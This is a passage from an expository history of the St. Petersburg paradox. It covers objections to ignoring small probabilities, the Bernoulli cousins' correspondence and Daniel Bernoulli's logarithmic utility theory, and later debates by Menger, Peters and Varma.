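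Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend their repaired version, because any sharp threshold leads to strange choices near it. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the holder accepts a 0.1% reduction in the chance that the ticket works, and repeats the offer 50,000 times. Someone who accepts every trade has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. With Nicolaus's threshold of 1/32, the holder accepts 3,464 trades and refuses the next. By then the holder has exchanged a certain year for a 97% chance of dying that night, but would not give up another 0.1% for any number of extra years.

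Lowering the threshold only moves the problem to smaller probabilities. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives with research that has one chance in 10¹⁸ of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Monton's threshold excludes the research, but it would not if the chance were one in 10¹⁵, and the research's expectation would then far exceed a thousand lives. Kosonen makes this objection in general terms, and allows that a vague threshold of the kind Nicolaus described might soften it.

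She considers exploitation a more serious problem. Suppose a player with a threshold of 1/32 will receive a ticket with a 1/20 chance of a great prize if a coin lands heads. His chance of the prize is 1/40, which he counts as nothing, so he will sell his claim to the ticket for a penny. If the coin then lands heads, the ticket's chance is 1/20, and he will pay a good deal to get it back. Kosonen also shows that ignoring small chances one person at a time can have very bad results for a group. When someone fires a gun into the air over a crowd, each person's risk may be negligible although the bullet will probably hit somebody. Nicolaus's lottery proposal had the same flaw, since somebody was certain to win the great prize.

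Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for deciding which small chances to ignore, including tail discounting, either brings back the extreme verdicts it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this dilemma.

Two replies give up the idea that low probability alone is a reason to ignore something. Martin Smith proposes asking how abnormal an outcome would be. A fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy requires something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing, whereas in a lottery every ticket is as normal a winner as any other. On his view, we may therefore ignore the risk of the accident, but not a lottery with somebody's life at stake, however many tickets it has. The proposal doesn't seem to help Nicolaus, because forty tails in a row are as normal as any other sequence of forty tosses.

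Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people rarely know enough to give a very unlikely event a definite probability, and that in such cases they sometimes have good reason to round it down to zero. That is a plausible answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises you a vast reward in return for your wallet. But the rules of Cramer's game fix the probabilities, and the chance of forty tails in a row is exactly 1 in 2⁴⁰.

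## Daniel Bernoulli's theory and Nicolaus's objection, 1728–1738

On 27 October 1728, a month after Cramer's second letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli put the problem to his cousin Daniel, then a professor at the academy in St Petersburg. Nicolaus described the coin game and mentioned that Cramer had sent a solution that did not entirely satisfy him. He did not say what the solution was, or that the coin was Cramer's idea. This may be why Daniel later printed the coin game as his cousin's own problem.

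Daniel wrote from Petersburg on 15 November, perhaps before this letter had reached him. He thought the fourth and fifth problems were easy, but called their solutions "a slight paradox". He attributed the paradox to the small probability that the doubling game would last more than 20 or 30 throws. With the die used in Montmort's book, the chance of more than 30 throws is 0.4%. Nicolaus answered in February 1729 that this did not resolve the real difficulty, which was whether it was right to give an infinite sum for the game, as he believed it was not.

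### What the other player can pay

Daniel gave his next answer in a now-lost letter to his father from late 1729. Nicolaus's reply shows that Daniel wanted to take the opponent's wealth into account. Nobody can pay the enormous prizes that make the expectation infinite, so a promise to pay them is worth no more than the opponent has.

A limit on the seller's wealth greatly lowers the price of the coin game. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, calculates that if no prize can exceed about a billion dollars, the expectation falls to $15, or to nearly $16 if the seller pays his whole billion whenever the prize would exceed it. Buffon observed that if heads had not come by the twenty-ninth toss, the entire wealth of France could not pay the winner. The value of the die game again stays much higher. Against an opponent with a billion écus, the doubling version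 is still worth more than five million écus. Against one with 1,024 écus, it is worth about 206, compared with 6 for the coin game.

Nicolaus did not accept this answer. On 4 February 1730 he asked Daniel to suppose that A has bound himself to play once with B on the terms of the fifth problem, and to say what A must pay B *hic et nunc* (here and now) to get out of playing.

A's limited funds still matter somewhat in this question, because B cannot collect more than 1,000 écus from a man who has only 1,000. But the question changes what is being valued. The earlier letters had mostly discussed what a player would give for the game, whereas here B already holds A's promise and the problem is to find what A owes him for it, an amount that A's poverty does not reduce.

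Daniel took almost a year to reply. In January 1731 he wrote that he no longer had the book and that the two problems were too vague for him to say anything more, except that one had to know how much the other player could pay. He still thought this a very sound method.

### Utility and the logarithm

Six months later, on 4 July 1731, Daniel sent Nicolaus a rough draft of his theory, saying he believed he had almost guessed his cousin's thought. According to Modesti's *On Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis of Daniel Bernoulli* (2024), Daniel presented his conclusions to the academy that same year, but the paper came out only in 1738. Louise Sommer translated it from Latin as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

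Daniel begins with a very poor man who has a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expectation is 10,000 ducats, but Daniel thinks the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it. If both are right, the ticket is not worth the same to everybody. He proposes to measure what a gain is worth to the person who receives it, which his translator calls its utility.

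He then assumes that a small gain brings a utility proportional to its size and inversely proportional to the wealth the person already has. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant,

dy = b dx/x.

Adding up these small gains from an initial wealth of a gives

y = b log(x/a).

On this assumption, going from 100 ducats to 200 brings as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Daniel counts the ability to earn as part of wealth, so by his definition only someone starving to death has nothing. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would not give up begging for fifty, and if he would stop for a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats.

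To value a gamble, suppose it pays g₁ with probability p₁, g₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its moral expectation is

b [p₁ log((a + g₁)/a) + p₂ log((a + g₂)/a) + …].

The gamble is worth the certain gain D that has the same utility, b log((a + D)/a). Setting the two equal, b drops out, and

a + D = (a + g₁)^p₁ × (a + g₂)^p₂ × …

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes, weighted by their probabilities. The old rule uses the arithmetic mean, which is larger whenever the outcomes differ.

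By the formula, an owner of the lottery ticket who has less than 40,500 ducats should sell it for 9,000, and someone without the ticket should buy it at that price only if he has more than 49,500. Someone whose wealth is between these amounts should keep the ticket if he has it, but should not buy it.

Every even bet is also a bad one under the formula. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance, each will end with 50 or 150, a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats. Insurance, however, can benefit both sides. In Daniel's example, a merchant named Caius expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, in a season when five ships in a hundred are lost. The insurer wants 800 rubles, although the expected loss is only 500. Caius should still pay if he has less than 5,043 rubles besides the goods, and the insurer should accept if he has more than 14,243.

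### The value of the coin game

For the coin game the formula becomes

a + D = (a + 1)^½ × (a + 2)^¼ × (a + 4)^⅛ × …

If the player owns nothing, the factors are powers of 2 whose exponents are 0, ¼, ²⁄₈, ³⁄₁₆ and so on. The exponents add up to 1, so the game is worth exactly 2 ducats. Daniel gives approximate values of 3, 4 and 6 ducats for players who own 10, 100 and 1,000. The table gives these values to one decimal place and includes the same calculation for Nicolaus's doubling die game.

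| Player's wealth | Coin game | Doubling die game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 72 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 219 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 886 |

Daniel said that a man would need a tremendous fortune before it made sense to pay 20 ducats for the coin game, but he did not say how large. For large fortunes, the game's value to the player rises by about one ducat each time the fortune quadruples, so a player would need about 286 billion ducats to justify paying 20.

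The 32 in the die column comes from the average number of misses before the first six, which is five. Each miss doubles the prize, and 2⁵ is 32. Daniel's theory improves on Cramer's by giving the die game a finite value, whereas Cramer's square root gives it an infinite one. But Daniel's values are still large. Under his theory, a man with 1,000 ducats should refuse 885 for the right to play, although he has only a 16% chance of winning more than that. If he didn't have the right, he would pay up to about 541 for it. Daniel's paper, like Cramer's letter, is persuasive partly because the game it considers uses a coin.

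### Ships and loans

In the letter that came with his draft, Daniel claimed that the Bernoullis who had lost everything in the bankruptcy of a Mr Muller might have saved something by attending to his principle. The printed paper makes the point with ships. Sempronius has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 abroad, which must come by sea, and one ship in ten perishes. If he uses one ship, he will end with 12,000 ducats nine times out of ten and with 4,000 otherwise. The goods abroad are then worth

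12,000^0.9 × 4,000^0.1 − 4,000 = 6,751 ducats.

If he divides them equally between two ships, both arrive with probability 0.81, one with probability 0.18 and neither with probability 0.01. The value rises to

12,000^0.81 × 8,000^0.18 × 4,000^0.01 − 4,000 = 7,033 ducats.

More ships raise it further, but never above the ordinary expectation of 7,200. Daniel stated this limit without proof. Bernard Bru, in his notes to the French translation, *Esquisse d'une théorie nouvelle de mesure du sort* (1985), credits Laplace with the first known proof. Bru also finds it curious that Daniel apparently missed a simpler argument for dividing the cargo, which is that with many ships the amount that arrives will very probably be close to 7,200.

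Nicolaus had already replied to the remark about Muller in a letter of 5 April 1732. A thousand coins lent to a merchant with a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt are worth 900, and two loans of 500 to two such merchants are together worth the same. He argued that Daniel's principles showed that a single large loan risks more sorrow, but not that it risks a greater loss. Everyone knew it was better to split the money, he wrote, because this lowers the chance of losing all of it from 1/10 to 1/100, and he quoted a Basel saying about too many eggs in one basket. He also asked what a man should do if he had to invest his money but could not lend it in small parts.

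His arithmetic is right if the two bankruptcies are independent, but it doesn't explain the advice, because splitting the loan also raises the chance of losing something from 10% to 19%. A lender would prefer two loans only if he thought losing the whole thousand was more than twice as bad as losing half of it, which is what Daniel's curve expresses. For Sempronius, with b set to 1, a fall from 12,000 ducats to 8,000 lowers utility by 0.41 units, and a fall from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers it by 0.69.

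### What one player owes another

The remarks on loans came at the end of the letter. Nicolaus began by thanking Daniel for the draft and calling the theory most ingenious, but then told him that it did not "solve the knot of the problem". He said the problem was to determine what one player owes the other, "according to justice or according to equity", in return for the advantage he gets from the game, so that the game is fair. It was not to measure the use or pleasure of winning a sum or the sorrow of losing one, or to find an equivalent between them.

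Nicolaus gave the example of two players who bet equal sums under equal conditions. Everyone considers that game fair, although by Daniel's theory the pleasure of winning does not equal the sorrow of losing. Daniel had described such a game himself, in which two players with 100 ducats each bet 50. Each player harms himself by betting, but neither wrongs the other.

The objection is strong if the theory has to answer the question of 1730. Suppose A must compensate B for not playing the coin game. The promise is worth about 3 ducats to B if he has 10, and about 6 if he has 1,000. A judge who used these figures would order A to pay the richer man twice as much for the same promise. By the same theory, A should be willing to pay almost his whole fortune to be released, because he will lose everything if heads comes late enough, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any payment between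 the two sums leaves both men better off, and the theory gives no way to determine which payment is just.

Nicolaus had no just price either. The argument from equal conditions is Huygens's, and it leads to the infinite sum that Nicolaus refused to accept. He copied out Cramer's solution for Daniel, noting that it ignored the player's existing wealth, and repeated his own argument for 2½ coins, which he admitted was not very exact. He thought he could find the game's exact value by combining Daniel's idea, Cramer's and his own rule of counting a small probability as nothing, but he did not try it. The result would have been close to his own figure. If a player with 100 ducats ignores every prize after the fifth toss, Daniel's formula makes the game worth 2.46 ducats, because the prizes still counted are too small for Daniel's utility curve to reduce their value much.

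In print, Daniel gave a milder account of this letter. He reported that his cousin was "in no way dissatisfied" with the theory for a man judging his own prospects, but thought the case different when a third person, rather like a judge, had to value a player's prospects fairly. Daniel added that he had discussed this in section 2, where he says the old rule rests on the idea that nobody's wishes deserve more weight than anyone else's, so only the terms of the gamble count. He allows that the highest judges might decide on that basis, but says people need advice on valuing a risk in their own circumstances. Bru thinks this passage is probably a reply to Nicolaus's letter, in which case Daniel added it after April 1732.

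If so, Daniel met the objection by narrowing his claim: he left the fair price to the judges and addressed only what a gamble is worth to the person who faces it. Yet a few pages later he presented the coin game as his cousin Nicolaus's problem and said that his principles solved it.

Daniel learned from Nicolaus about Cramer's 1728 letter and quoted most of it at the end of his paper. He wrote that it seemed miraculous that he and Cramer had independently reached such similar ideas. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, still thinks it reasonable to date expected utility from Daniel, who reached it without knowing of Cramer's work and argued for it far more fully and systematically.

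### Menger's faster-growing prizes

Economists largely ignored the paper until the 1870s. In 1934 Karl Menger argued that the logarithm solves the paradox only because the prizes do not grow fast enough. For any utility without an upper limit, one can choose successive prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on units of utility. Each toss then adds one unit to the moral expectation, so the total is again infinite.

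An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case against logarithmic utility, with prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ dollars and so on, whose base-10 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Menger's own version accounts for the player's wealth, multiplying it by e² (about 7.4) if heads comes on the first toss, e⁴ (about 55) on the second, e⁸ (about 2,981) on the third, and so on.

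Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, agrees, and Modesti notes that Kenneth Arrow later added a lower limit, which would also rule out the infinite loss A faces when he risks ruin. Of the proposals from 1728 to 1738, only Cramer's cap sets an upper limit.

Peters (2011) contends that Menger made a mathematical mistake by leaving out the price of the ticket. Someone who plays Menger's game multiplies his wealth by at least 7.4. If he pays less than 7.4 times his wealth, borrowing as needed, he cannot end with nothing, and under logarithmic utility he should play. At any higher price he risks ruin and should refuse. The highest price he should accept is therefore finite. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) describes logarithmic utility's exclusion of possible ruin as a no-bankruptcy condition.

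Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger was asking something else. If U is utility, W is the player's wealth and Xᵢ is the prize when heads first comes on toss i, the highest price f that the player would pay satisfies

U(W) = ½U(W − f + X₁) + ¼U(W − f + X₂) + …

The certain sum f* that he would accept instead of the game satisfies

U(W + f*) = ½U(W + X₁) + ¼U(W + X₂) + …

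With the logarithm, the buying price f is finite in Menger's game, as Peters says, but the selling price f* is infinite, since the player would rather have the game than any certain sum. Varma is right that an infinite selling price is enough for Menger's conclusion. The selling price is also what matters for B in Nicolaus's question of 1730, where B already has the right to play and A wants to buy him out. Even the finite buying price is risky. A player who paid almost 7.4 times his wealth would have an even chance of being left with next to nothing, and Peters accepts that real people would be ill-advised to follow the rule literally here.

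Peters has a better case against Daniel's treatment of the ticket price. Section 7 of the 1738 paper sets the utility lost by paying the price equal to the utility expected from the prizes, but it adds the prizes to the player's full wealth, as if he had not paid. Peters points out in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that nobody following this rule would pay a dollar to receive a dollar. A man with 10 ducats would pay only 5 for a certain prize of 10, because halving his wealth loses him as much utility as doubling it gains. In section 19 Daniel correctly subtracts the price before adding the prize. The error makes little difference to the coin game, where a player with 100 ducats should pay 4.20 ducats by the method of section 7 and 4.36 by that of section 19.

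Peters prefers to do without utility. Wealth tends to grow by multiplication, because people can invest their winnings, and the long-run growth rate of a fortune repeatedly exposed to the same kind of gamble is an average of logarithms. A player who wants his wealth to grow should therefore follow Daniel's formula, whatever pleasure money gives him. Varma objects that a single random number can replace the tosses, so that the game takes no time. This objection seems to miss the point, because Peters already treats each game as instantaneous and lets time pass between games. A greater difficulty is that in Nicolaus's problem A plays only once, and Peters concedes that mathematics cannot settle what to do about a one-off gamble.
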